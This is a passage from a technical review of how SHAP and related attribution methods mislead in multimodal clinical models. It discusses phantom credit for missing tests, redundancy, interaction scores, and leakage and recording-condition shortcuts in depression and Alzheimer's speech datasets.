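The choice of reference explains part of the result. Clark and colleagues used an all-zero reference for Gradient SHAP, and zero stood for black. When they reversed the colour code so that zero stood for white, the classifiers were about as accurate as before, but Gradient SHAP now gave the watermark's area less credit when the watermark was present than when it was absent.

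For example, suppose a pixel in a linear model has a brightness of 0.9 and a weight of 0.2. With a reference of zero, its attribution is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Reversing the code, so that 0 means white and 1 means black, changes the value to 0.1 and the weight to −0.2. The attribution becomes −0.02, although the picture and the prediction are the same. If the reference is instead the average brightness, 0.5, the attribution is 0.08 under both codes.

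This effect should not occur with TreeSHAP when the reference is a sample of real patients, because reversing a column doesn't change how a decision tree can divide people. It is a greater concern for neural networks that process spectrograms (pictures of sound) or embeddings, if the analyst replaces absent inputs with zeros. A loud recording might then get more credit than a quiet one because its values are further from zero. The watermark study doesn't show how large the effect would be, but an analyst can find out by changing the reference.

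### Credit for tests a patient never had

SHAP can give credit to an input that nobody measured, even though that input can't be informative about the patient. This is called phantom attribution. It happens when a test is missing and the researcher fills in a substitute, which SHAP treats like any other value.

In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Firuz Kamalov measured how much credit goes to such substitutes. The study used 307 people with mild cognitive impairment, 91 of whom developed Alzheimer's dementia within three years. All had complete data for six modalities: demographics, cognitive tests, MRI scans, PET scans for amyloid (a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease), spinal fluid tests and a genetic test. Kamalov hid every possible combination of the last four, which are costly, and calculated the percentage of absolute attribution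 that went to the hidden modalities. Kamalov treated each modality as a single player and included every coalition in the calculation.

Kamalov compared five ways of handling a missing modality, each with two references: a patient with average values for everything, and a background sample of real people from the training data.

| Method for missing modalities | AUC with modalities hidden | Phantom share, average patient | Phantom share, background sample |
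|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the average | 0.881 | 0% | 17.8% |
| Fill in several estimates based on the other tests | 0.892 | 20.7% | 22.6% |
| Fill in the average and add a "missing" flag | 0.897 | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| Use a learned placeholder | 0.893 | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| Leave the modality out of the network | 0.895 | 19.0% | 13.1% |

With the background sample, hidden modalities got 12% to 23% of the attribution on average, and 28% to 45% when all four were hidden. The predictions were still good, with AUCs only slightly below the 0.907 to 0.916 reached with complete data, so no one would have noticed the problem from the accuracy.

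Under the paper's definition, a missing test should get exactly zero credit. A modality outside a coalition takes the same substitute that the method uses for a missing test, so if a patient has no PET scan, adding PET to a coalition would replace the substitute with itself and leave the output unchanged. The credits above zero make sense only if the calculation compared the substitute with a separate reference, which is how Kamalov explains them later in the paper.

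Suppose half the patients in the background sample have low amyloid and a predicted risk of 10%, and half have high amyloid and a predicted risk of 60%, so the average risk is 35%. A patient without a PET scan is assigned the average amyloid level. If risk rises steeply only above that level, the model may predict 20% for this patient. Compared with the background sample, PET then gets −15 percentage points of credit, as if a scan had shown a reassuring result. It gets no credit when the reference is the average patient, because the filled-in amyloid level is the same as the reference level.

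This is why the first row of the table has a phantom share of 0%. Kamalov calls the zero an artefact and recommends the background sample as the default. The zero comes from two choices that happen to match, and it doesn't show that the model handles missing tests any better, although it does fit the fact that nobody scanned the patient.

Estimating missing PET results from the other tests creates a different problem. A patient with poor memory scores will tend to get a high amyloid estimate, and PET then gets credit for information that came from the memory tests. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) found more generally that filling in missing inputs before calculating Shapley values caused systematic errors with all the standard methods it considered. The mean squared error was up to 3.1 times that of methods that left the gaps unfilled.

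Kamalov suggests that some of the credit given to the placeholder and to leaving a modality out may be legitimate, because a missing test can itself be informative. For example, doctors may order fewer scans for certain patients. That is true of many clinical records but is a doubtful explanation here, since these models were trained on complete records with modalities removed at random.

Phantom attribution can affect a modality's overall share as well as individual explanations. The wider group that Kamalov drew on included 763 people with a known outcome, and 382 of them had no PET scan. An average PET share across all 763 would include the credit given to PET for those 382 people.

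### From phantom credit to written reports

Some clinical systems pass SHAP values to a language model, which writes a summary for the doctor. Kamalov had three open-weight models of different sizes and Claude Sonnet 5.5 write a total of 51,200 such summaries, and checked them against the data.

When the prompt didn't name the missing tests, the open-weight models acknowledged a missing test only 48% of the time. One report treated missing MRI, PET, spinal fluid and genetic tests as reassuring negative findings. Naming the missing tests in the prompt raised the acknowledgement rate to 88% and cut the share of relevant claims that used missing tests as evidence from 2.1% to 0.1%.

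It did not help the models judge whether a missing test was worth doing. Kamalov checked this by restoring the hidden result and seeing whether the predicted risk changed by at least 10 percentage points. Before the checking step, the open-weight models' claims were right only 27% to 41% of the time. Some reports described a PET scan as unlikely to matter because its contribution was small, but that contribution came from the value substituted for the missing result. Restoring the PET result changed the risk by at least 10 points in 26% to 43% of cases. Checking each claim against the prediction model and asking for corrections raised accuracy to 69% for the open-weight models and 99.9% for Claude.

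Reports were also more likely to cite a missing test as evidence when its phantom share was larger. Kamalov estimates that the odds double as phantom share rises from 0% to 100%, so a rise of 10 percentage points would increase them by only about 7%. This is much less than the effect of telling the language model which tests were missing.

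## When inputs overlap or work only together

Two modalities can carry the same information about an illness, in which case a model gains little from using both. This is a problem for the fourth premise, that the transcript doesn't contain what the voice reveals. It also makes small shares hard to interpret, because an input the model hardly uses may be as informative as the one it relies on.

### Redundant, unique and joint information

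Mutual information, $I(X;Y)$, measures in bits how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Partial information decomposition (PID) divides the information that two modalities give about an outcome into four parts, which *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026) sets out as follows:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=R+U_1+U_2+S$$

$$I(X_1;Y)=R+U_1 \qquad I(X_2;Y)=R+U_2$$

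$R$ is redundant information, which either modality provides alone. $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the unique information that only the first and only the second modality provide, respectively. $S$ is joint information, usually called synergy, which requires both modalities.

Suppose half the patients are depressed, so the label contains one bit. If the voice and the transcript each reveal the label, $R$ is one bit and the other parts are zero. If patients are depressed exactly when their tone doesn't match their words, $S$ is one bit and neither modality alone predicts the label. *BioSync* (2026) simulates data of this second kind, where the class is the sign of the product of a heart-rate signal and a brain-wave signal. The noise microphone also contributes only jointly. It has no mutual information with severity, so its redundant and unique parts must both be zero.

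*Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* (2025) points out that there are only three equations for four unknowns. Researchers therefore have to add a definition of redundancy, and *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) reviews the many candidates. The choice can change the results a lot. Suppose the outcome records two independent yes-or-no facts, and the voice reveals one and the transcript the other. Most people would call this two bits of unique information, and a widely used measure by Bertschinger and colleagues gives the same result. The original measure, by Williams and Beer, gives one redundant bit and one joint bit, because it compares how much each modality reveals without checking whether they reveal the same thing.

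Subtracting the two single-modality amounts from the total avoids this choice, but it gives only the difference $S-R$. If a model needs one bit that both modalities contain and another that only their combination reveals, the two cancel and the result is zero. *Multimodal Learning Without Labeled Multimodal Data* (2023) criticises a score of this type for that reason.

*Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (2023) emphasises that PID, unlike Shapley values, describes the data before anyone trains a model. A SHAP share describes one fitted model, and many models can fit the same data equally well.

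### Identical inputs, different shares

Suppose the voice score $x_1$ and the transcript score $x_2$ are identical for every patient. The following models then make the same prediction for every patient, but their marginal SHAP shares differ:

| Model | Voice share | Transcript share |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 100% | 0% |
| $x_2$ | 0% | 100% |
| $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 50% | 50% |
| $3x_1-2x_2$ | 60% | 40% |

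No accuracy test on real patients could tell these models apart. (Conditional SHAP gives 50/50 for all of them, which reflects the overlap but hides what each model uses.)

The training method determines which model we get. A linear regression with a penalty on squared weights averages the two columns, because that keeps both weights small. A decision tree that has split on one column gains nothing by splitting on its copy, so which column it uses may depend on column order or a random seed.

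If you retrained the model without the voice or without the transcript, accuracy would stay the same. Each input would therefore look useless, even though the model would fail if you removed both.

Real modalities are never exact copies, but partial overlap has the same effect to a lesser degree. This overlap could affect the shares that Hamza-Cherif and Settouti report, since their audio and video features are correlated.

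### MinShap: the smallest contribution instead of the average

Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, use a chain of three inputs to show how averaging hides redundancy. $X_1$ affects $X_2$, which affects $X_3$, which affects the outcome $Y$. Each step adds independent noise with a variance of 1, and $X_1$ also has a variance of 1. The value of a set of inputs is the amount of variance in $Y$ that it can explain. For example, $X_2$ adds 2 if it arrives first, 1 if only $X_1$ is already there, and nothing once $X_3$ is known. The table lists what each input adds in the six possible orders of arrival, from the largest amount to the smallest:

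| Input | Amounts added | Average (Shapley value) | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2/6 | 0 |
| $X_2$ | 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 5/6 | 0 |
| $X_3$ | 3, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 11/6 | 1 |

$X_1$ and $X_2$ together get 39% of the credit, although they add nothing once $X_3$ is known. The minimum gives both zero, so only $X_3$ gets credit.

These values come from the best possible predictor for each set of inputs, not from one fitted model. When all three inputs are available, the best predictor is $X_3$ alone, so marginal SHAP would give the other two zero. The example is therefore a warning about performance-based Shapley values and conditional SHAP more than about marginal SHAP.

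Zheng and Raskutti argue that methods that measure what each input adds when it comes last become unreliable when inputs depend strongly on one another. In their experiments, selecting inputs by the minimum was more accurate and more stable.

The minimum identifies redundant inputs correctly only if an input that adds nothing to one set of inputs also adds nothing to any larger set, an assumption called null monotonicity. This follows from two other assumptions, that effects don't cancel out by accident (faithfulness) and that the outcome doesn't cause any of the inputs.

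That last assumption is usually false in diagnosis, since depression changes how people speak. In the two-microphone example, severity affects the speech channel. The noise channel adds nothing alone, so its minimum is zero, but without it the best model explains only half the variance. Predicting a future diagnosis doesn't necessarily solve this, because although a diagnosis made in three years can't affect today's speech, an unmeasured illness can cause both. The noise channel would then look redundant again. If tone and words predict depression only in combination, the faithfulness assumption fails instead, and each input has a minimum of zero.

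A minimum above zero is easier to interpret, because it means the input adds something even when all the others are present. A minimum of zero shows at most that we can drop that one input. For example, if the voice and transcript scores were identical, both would have a minimum of zero, but we could drop only one of them.

### Interaction scores and what their sign means

An interaction score measures how far the joint effect of two inputs differs from the sum of their separate effects. For audio $A$ and text $T$, it is

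$$\Delta = v(A,T)-v(A)-v(T)+v(\varnothing)$$

In the example that introduced Shapley values, the interaction is 0.66 − 0.40 − 0.60 + 0.30 = −0.04. Shapley values split this equally between the two inputs, so audio got 0.08 instead of 0.10 and text got 0.28 instead of 0.30.

InterSHAP expresses the interaction as a percentage of the model's total behaviour. Here that is 0.04 / (0.10 + 0.30 + 0.04), or 9%. *MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) calculates the interaction between each image patch and each text token, averaging over which other patches and tokens are present.

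Researchers often interpret a negative interaction as a sign of overlap. Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, take it to indicate redundancy, and Wang and Wang take it to indicate "conflict or redundancy". We can test this with the identical scores. Suppose both are always 0 or always 1 for a given patient, absent scores count as 0, and this patient's scores are 1:

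| Model | Voice only | Transcript only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the scores | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Larger of the scores | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Product of the scores | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

All three models make the same prediction for every real patient, and the two inputs are completely redundant in each case. Yet the interaction can be zero, negative or positive.

The sign of the interaction also depends on the scale of the output. Suppose the voice and the transcript each multiply the odds of depression by 4. From a baseline probability of 0.50, either input alone raises the output to 0.80 and both together raise it to 0.94, so the interaction is −0.16. From a baseline of 0.10, either input alone raises it to 0.31 and both together raise it to 0.64, so the interaction is +0.12. If the output is measured in log-odds, the interaction is zero in both cases.

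So a negative score alone isn't evidence of redundancy. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) contrasts single signed scores with methods that report unique, redundant and synergistic parts separately. *InstaSHAP* (2025) also distinguishes redundant from synergistic interactions when inputs are correlated.

The sign of an interaction also doesn't show whether it helped. One of Wang and Wang's models correctly answered "no" when asked whether both dogs in a picture were white, even though negative interactions outweighed positive ones. Another answer, about the colour of a bottle top, was wrong because the question interacted with colourful objects elsewhere in the fridge. In that case, 62% of the total interaction was positive.

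Over whole datasets, the positive fraction was 51.5% for general questions about pictures (75% accuracy) and 51.7% for diagnosing rare diseases from faces (63% accuracy). Sampling error alone would produce a fraction near 50%, so I would not conclude from these figures that the two models combine images and text in similar ways.

### SHAPE and the glioma study

In 2022, *SHAPE* applied the same formula with accuracy as the value function, and called the result a cooperation score. With neither modality present, it used the accuracy of always predicting the most common class. These are the results for early fusion:

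| Task | Accuracy with one input | Accuracy with both | Cooperation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | Text 94.9%, image 42.0% | 95.0% | 1.0 |
| Sentiment of video clips (CMU-MOSEI) | Text 80.2%, audio 71.0% | 80.2% | 0.0 |
| Logical relation between two sentences (SNLI) | First 33.8%, second 66.3% | 82.5% | 42.5 |

The cooperation score was high, at 10.6, only for the third task, which requires comparing the two sentences. Late fusion reached just 69.8% on that task.

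Audio contributed almost nothing on CMU-MOSEI. The audio model was right 71.0% of the time, the same as always answering "positive", so it showed no predictive value of its own. Audio therefore isn't redundant with the text in the PID sense, which would require both to carry the same information about the sentiment.

Swift and colleagues applied InterSHAP to glioma, a type of brain tumour. They used microscope images of tumour tissue and measurements of gene activity (RNA) from 575 patients to predict survival. Their performance measure, the C-index, is the probability that a model ranks two patients correctly by survival time, so guessing gets 0.5. They compared four ways of combining the inputs:

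| Model | C-index | Images | RNA | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 0.636 | 42.2% | 53.0% | 4.8% |
| Cross-attention | 0.814 | 43.2% | 53.8% | 3.0% |
| Bilinear fusion | 0.819 | 36.8% | 59.5% | 3.7% |
| Gated fusion | 0.807 | 43.7% | 51.8% | 4.5% |

Even the bilinear fusion model, which is built to capture interactions by multiplying image features by RNA features, showed little interaction. Swift and colleagues conclude that the models mostly add up separate signals, and that more interaction doesn't explain why some models perform better.

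The first conclusion is better supported than any ranking of the models. In ten-fold cross-validation, the early-fusion design's interaction averaged only 1.05%, so its figure varied more between analyses than the four models' figures differed from one another.

The low percentages also depend on two choices Swift and colleagues made. First, they measured interaction in the log of the predicted risk. On the risk scale, a model that only adds log-risks of 0.4 and 0.6 would appear to have an interaction of 0.40, because the relative risks are 1.49 and 1.82 separately and 2.72 together. Second, they replaced absent modalities with average embeddings. Using zeros instead raised the cross-attention model's interaction from 3.0% to 12.1%.

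Percentages from different papers may not be comparable. Swift and colleagues' published formulas count part of the interaction twice, once within the Shapley values and once separately. On data with purely joint information, these formulas would give about 33%, but the paper reports 99.7%, so the actual calculation presumably differed.

None of this shows whether images and RNA carry overlapping information. Adding or averaging two scores involves no interaction, whether the scores are identical or unrelated. All four models outperformed single-input models, which is better evidence that each input adds something. Swift and colleagues also note that they trained the image and RNA encoders separately, which may have removed interactions before the inputs were combined.

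### How training settles on one modality

A model trained on two modalities learns from a single error, the gap between its prediction and the label. Once one modality has reduced that error, little remains to train the model to use the other.

Suppose the transcript and the voice both reveal the outcome $x$ exactly, but the transcript is recorded as $3x$ and the voice as $x$. The model multiplies each by a weight, adds the results, and starts with both weights at zero. Standard gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error times the input, so the transcript's weight grows three times as fast. Each unit of that weight also adds three times as much to the prediction. When the error reaches zero, the transcript supplies 90% of the prediction and the voice 10%, even though a model trained on either one alone would have predicted $x$ perfectly.

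In a real network, one modality may be easier to learn for many other reasons, such as a better pretrained encoder. If the harder modality also has unique information, the model may never learn to use that information well.

Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *MSCR*, report results that fit this account. On recordings of actors expressing emotions (CREMA-D), audio alone got 60.6% right and video alone 55.4%. Combining the two separately trained models got 71.7%, but training one model on both got only 62.6%. The same thing happened on two other tasks with video and sound, but not on sentiment tasks with video and text:

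| Task | Trained separately, then combined | Trained jointly | MCR (2025) | MSCR (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acted emotions (CREMA-D) | 71.7% | 62.6% | 74.5% | 75.7% |
| Events (AVE) | 70.5% | 66.7% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| Actions (UCF101) | 52.8% | 47.7% | 52.9% | 54.4% |
| Sentiment (MOSI) | 70.5% | 73.0% | 75.3% | 76.8% |
| Sentiment (MOSEI) | 78.4% | 80.5% | 80.8% | 81.3% |

The last two columns cover methods that rebalance the modalities during training. MCR rewards each encoder for increasing its own influence on the prediction. MSCR adds a penalty for depending too heavily on one modality and a reward for beating the average of the single-modality predictions. Of eight older balancing methods tested on CREMA-D, only one did better than combining separately trained models, by 0.2 points.

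Balancing doesn't guarantee that a model uses joint information. Chen, Wen and colleagues looked at cases that every single-modality predictor got wrong. The MCR model got 10% of these right on CREMA-D and the MSCR model 18%. (Each model has its own single-modality predictors, so the two rates don't come from exactly the same cases.)

An overall balance between modalities can also hide differences between cases. In *Enhancing Multimodal Cooperation via Sample-level Modality Valuation*, Wei, Feng and colleagues (2023) describe two motorcycling clips, one where the motorcycle is hard to see and one where a wheel is clearly visible, and a different modality contributed more to each. They give the weaker modality extra training on the clips where it contributes least.

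These methods change how a model uses its inputs without changing the data. MSCR raised the InterSHAP percentage on CREMA-D from 5.2% to 10.3%. *InfMasking* (2026) raised it from 0.25% to 8.91% on the MUTE dataset, and *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) raised it from 1.34% to 2.54% on the clinical dataset MIMIC. A low percentage may therefore mean that a model hasn't learned to use the joint information in the data.

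### Overlap between video, sound and transcript

*Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* offers an unusually complete set of comparisons. Its model predicts brain activity in people watching the television series *Friends*, using the video, the sound and the transcript. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity. These are the results as percentages of the full model's score:

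| Input | Score with this input alone | Score lost by removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 71% | 21% |
| Audio | 76% | 20% |
| Transcript | 30% | 3% |

Inputs that share nothing can still each do much better alone than their removal would suggest, which is the paper's reason for calling these inputs largely redundant. This happens because the squares of the correlations add up for independent signals, not the correlations themselves. Two equally useful inputs with nothing in common would each reach $\sqrt{1/2}$, or 71%, of the full score alone, and removing either would lower the score by 29%. The observed losses of 20% and 21% suggest some overlap, but less than the first column seems to show. Similarly, removing a transcript that shared nothing with the other inputs would lower the score by about 5%, not far above the observed 3%.

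Retraining gives stronger evidence. A model trained without audio scored only about 7% lower than a matching model trained with it. Video and the transcript can therefore supply most of what audio supplied, even though the model trained with audio relied on it.

Fine-tuning also shifted credit between overlapping inputs. The fine-tuned model's audio contribution was 39% higher and its text contribution 17% lower than in a version whose pretrained network stayed fixed. The performance drop from removing the transcript shrank by more than a third. According to the researchers, the fine-tuned model gets from the sound of speech what the fixed version got from the written words. The dominant modality changed in 249 of 1,000 brain regions, always to audio, although the programme and the brain recordings were the same.

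### A depression model that gives the voice no weight

Kang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?*, trained three separate models on DAIC-WOZ: one on the sound of the voice, one on the participant's words, and one on 24 measures of timing, such as pauses and the delay before an answer. They then took a weighted average of the three predicted probabilities, with the weights that gave the highest macro-F1 on the development set. Those weights were 0.0 for the voice, 0.3 for the words and 0.7 for timing.

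Any faithful measure of reliance would give the voice a share of zero in this model. That doesn't mean the voice contains no information, and the results for pairs of inputs show why:

| Inputs | Weights | Macro-F1, development | Macro-F1, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | – | 0.673 | 0.545 |
| Words | – | 0.690 | 0.631 |
| Timing | – | 0.746 | 0.631 |
| Voice and words | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.700 | 0.568 |
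| Voice and timing | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.775 | 0.612 |
| Words and timing | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.804 | 0.669 |
| All three | 0.0, 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.804 | 0.669 |

The voice got some weight when paired with either the words or timing, but none when combined with both, as we would expect if the words and timing together covered the useful information in the voice. But the test results suggest a weak input at least as much as a redundant one. Adding the voice to the words lowered the test score from 0.631 to 0.568, and adding it to timing lowered the score to 0.612.

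The zero weight for voice is also imprecise. Kang and colleagues tried weights in steps of 0.1 on 33 people, so a small useful weight could easily have come out as zero. The 95% interval for the chosen model's development score is 0.643 to 0.935. They caution that voice's weak contribution may be specific to their acoustic model and participants.

The result also depends on what counts as audio. Hu and colleagues counted long pauses as audio, whereas Kang and colleagues put pauses in the timing model. If Kang and colleagues had counted timing as audio, audio would have had a weight of 0.7 instead of zero.

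## When a strong input reflects how the data were collected

An input can meet the first four premises and still contain no information about the illness. Suppose researchers record patients in a hospital and healthy volunteers in a university office. A model could use the background noise, predict better because of it, and get information from it that no other input has. The fifth premise, that the information concerns the illness, would then be false.

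### Leakage, shortcuts and label contamination

Three problems can make an input seem more clinically informative than it is. They differ in what happens when the model meets new people:

| Problem | What the model learns | New people in the same study | New people elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation leakage | Facts about the test cases themselves | Fails | Fails |
| Shortcut | A cue that comes from how the researchers made the dataset | Works | Usually fails |
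| Label contamination | A diagnosis that the input already contains | Works | Works only if someone has already made the diagnosis |

Leakage is a fault in the test, as in the deliberate leak that raised Hamza-Cherif and Settouti's scores by 27 to 33 points. In speech research, it often comes from cutting recordings into segments and putting one person's segments in both the training and test sets. Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, measured the effect on DAIC-WOZ. They trained the same speech model twice on 5,117 segments, once without any of the 38 test speakers and once with other segments from all of them. On the same test segments, accuracy was 58.74% without the overlap and 97.65% with it.

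Each participant gave one interview and has one label, so a model that recognises the voice can recall the label. With the overlap, the model's features identified the right speaker 91% of the time, against about 3% by chance. Yeh and colleagues conclude that features related to depression are entangled with speaker identity, but memorising voices would explain the 97.65% even if the model had learned nothing about depression. The 58.74% is lower than the 70% that always answering "not depressed" would score across all DAIC-WOZ participants.

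This problem is widespread. In *The Illusion of Detection*, Sha, Qualter and colleagues re-examined 25 studies that detect depression from audio and found leakage, or a high risk of it, in 12. They then tried to predict depression from the voices of about 770 people recorded in varied real-world settings, with no speaker in both the training and test sets, and found no reliable signal. That result may not apply to long clinical interviews, but it makes high scores from tests with leakage harder to believe.

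Leakage could also change a modality's share. If voices identify people better than average facial measurements do, training on overlapping speakers would make the model rely more on audio.

### Why SHAP can't separate a shortcut from a symptom

Suppose half the people in a study are patients and half are controls. A model starts everyone at a 0.50 probability of being a patient, then adds 0.30 if one audio column is high and subtracts 0.30 if it is low. The column is high for 90% of patients and 10% of controls.

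In one version of the study, the column measures slow speech. In the other, it measures the hum of an air conditioner in the room where the clinic recorded most of its patients. The numbers are the same in both versions, so every calculation on them gives the same result:

| Measure | Slow speech | Air conditioner |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the SHAP attribution | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
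| Accuracy after shuffling the column | 50% | 50% |
| Information about the label | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Accuracy if everyone is recorded in the same room | 90% | 50% |

The SHAP values are correct in both versions because the column does drive the prediction. Switching between marginal and conditional SHAP wouldn't help tell the versions apart, and neither would treating each modality as a single player. Testing each input alone exposed the noise microphone as a suppressor, but it doesn't work here because the air conditioner predicts the label on its own. Only the last row distinguishes the two versions, and it requires new recordings or knowledge of how the researchers made the old ones.

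### What the interviewer asked

In DAIC-WOZ, a hidden operator chose what Ellie said next. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) tested whether those prompts alone could be used to predict who was depressed. They trained Longformer, a language model for long documents, and a graph convolutional network (GCN), which links interviews to the words in them and estimates how strongly each word indicates depression. They trained each model once on the participant's words and once on Ellie's.

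Watawana and colleagues repeated the comparison on three corpora, including ANDROIDS, a set of Italian interviews with 64 depressed people and 52 controls. These are the macro-F1 scores on the development sets (for ANDROIDS, averages over five folds):

| Corpus and study | Longformer, prompts only | Longformer, participant only | GCN, prompts only | GCN, participant only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ, Burdisso and colleagues | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
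| DAIC-WOZ, Watawana and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| E-DAIC, Watawana and colleagues | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| ANDROIDS, Watawana and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Models classify surprisingly well from the prompts, which contain none of the participant's words. It is less certain that the prompts work better than the participant's words. The DAIC-WOZ development set has 35 interviews, and the published F1 scores imply that the GCN classified 31 correctly from the prompts and 30 from the participant's words. The corresponding numbers for Longformer in the 2024 study were 30 and 26.

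The words in Ellie's prompts that the GCN linked to depression clustered in a narrow band after the interview's halfway point, where she asks about past mental health problems. Longformer still scored 0.84 when Burdisso and colleagues trained it on only the second half of her prompts, but it scored 0.60 with only the first half. Evidence in the participants' words was spread across the interview, and Longformer scored 0.67 with the first half and 0.73 with the second.

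In one interview, the GCN relied on just four of Ellie's questions, all from a passage where she asked whether the participant had been diagnosed with depression and then how long ago. The second question makes sense only after a "yes", so the prompts contain the participant's answer, which is label contamination. A past diagnosis isn't the same as a high PHQ-8 score today, but the two are closely related, and a model that depends on past diagnoses would be little use for finding people with undiagnosed depression.

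The results were less consistent on the official test sets. On DAIC-WOZ, Longformer scored 0.53 from the prompts and 0.68 from the participant's words, while the GCN scored 0.62 and 0.59. On E-DAIC, Longformer scored 0.56 from the prompts and 0.40 from the participant's words. Watawana and colleagues had picked the best settings on the development sets, which probably inflated the development scores. Models can predict the label from the prompts, but they don't always do so better than from the participant's words.

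In ANDROIDS, by contrast, the controls match the patients in age, gender and education, so those can't easily explain a score of 0.98. The GCN focused on questions about family, the past week and work. Perhaps the interviewers spoke differently to patients. The transcripts may also reflect features of the audio, because Watawana and colleagues produced them by automatic speech recognition. One of their E-DAIC excerpts attributes "Thanks for watching!" to the interviewer, a phrase that speech recognisers sometimes output when the audio is nearly silent. If the silences differed between groups, such errors could carry a recording artefact into the text.

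### Does removing the prompts make the text safe?

Both studies used only text, and neither calculated SHAP values or modality shares, so they don't show how much of any published text share comes from prompts. They do show that a text share is ambiguous if the model read both speakers' lines. Audio shares could be ambiguous for the same reason, since the recordings also include Ellie's voice. Burdisso and colleagues left that possibility for later work.

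Text can dominate even when the model doesn't see the prompts. Tang and colleagues used only the participant's side of the conversation, yet shuffling the transcripts between participants changed 81–82% of the predictions. Shuffling the video changed 5%, and shuffling the audio changed none. This is partly because they trained the text model first and then kept it fixed while adding the other modalities.

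Watawana and colleagues argue that models restricted to participants' words learn genuine linguistic cues, because the evidence these models use is spread over the whole interview. The spread gives their argument some support, but participants can state their diagnosis too. In the interview with the four questions, the participant describes being sent to a therapist, a psychologist and a psychiatrist. A better test would be to delete every passage about diagnosis and treatment, from both speakers, and measure the remaining accuracy.

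The problem may be worse in data from social media. *DepressionAgent* (2026) describes a system that combines text, sound and video. It reports 89.60% accuracy from text alone on D-Vlog, a collection of video blogs, and 92.43% with sound and video added. The paper attributes the strength of text to people's statements about themselves. If the people who labelled the videos also relied on those statements, the transcript contains the label, and text would be certain to receive a large share of the SHAP attribution.

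### Alzheimer's disease detected from silence

The clearest shortcut in clinical speech comes from the Pitt corpus, in which people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy controls describe a drawing of a kitchen scene. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, trained a speech model on the full recordings, on the participant's speech alone, and on the silences alone. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's body language.) They did the same with Mandarin recordings of the same task, then repeated everything after reducing background noise and equalising the volume. The accuracies were:

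| Recordings | Full | Participant's speech | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2% | 90.3% | 98.9% |
| Pitt, processed | 82.0% | 77.4% | 63.1% |
| Mandarin, original | 81.0% | 73.5% | 57.3% |
| Mandarin, processed | 80.7% | 74.8% | 58.8% |

In the original Pitt recordings, silence predicted the diagnosis better than speech did, and processing the recordings removed most of that advantage. The same processing hardly changed the Mandarin results, so it probably didn't destroy much information about the disease. The advantage most likely came from differences in background noise or recording conditions between the two diagnostic groups. It didn't come from leakage, because Liu and colleagues used only one recording per participant.

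They also trained a model on participants' speech and tested it on the interviewer's voice, giving each clip the participant's label. Accuracy was 83.1% on the Pitt corpus and 64.1% on the Mandarin data. An interviewer might speak differently to someone with dementia, but the result from silence fits better with the model picking up background noise present in both speakers' clips.

Audio could easily dominate a multimodal model trained on the original Pitt recordings. The 82.0% result on the processed recordings is still well above chance, which suggests that speech does carry information about Alzheimer's disease. So the conclusion "audio is informative" could be right even when most of audio's credit reflects the recording environment.

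### Silence in five more speech corpora

Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, ran a similar test on five other corpora. They used three sets of audio features: ComParE (6,373 measurements), eGeMAPS (88 measurements) and embeddings from wav2vec 2.0, a neural network pretrained on speech. They trained on about 80% of the speakers and tested on the rest. The scores are weighted F1, which averages the F1 for each class in proportion to its size:

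| Corpus | Features | Full recording | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-DAIC (depression) | ComParE | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| | eGeMAPS | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| | wav2vec 2.0 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| TORGO (dysarthria) | ComParE | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| | eGeMAPS | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| | wav2vec 2.0 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Neurovoz (Parkinson's disease) | ComParE | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| | eGeMAPS | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| | wav2vec 2.0 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
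| MDVR-KCL (Parkinson's disease) | ComParE | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| | eGeMAPS | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| | wav2vec 2.0 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| UCLASS (recording site) | ComParE | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| | eGeMAPS | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| | wav2vec 2.0 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The E-DAIC scores look like evidence of a shortcut until you compare them with a model that ignores its input. The official labels count 209 people as not depressed and 66 as depressed. Always answering "not depressed" gives an F1 of 418/484 = 0.86 for the larger class and 0 for the smaller one. The weighted F1 is therefore

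$$\frac{209}{275}\times 0.86 + \frac{66}{275}\times 0 \approx 0.66$$

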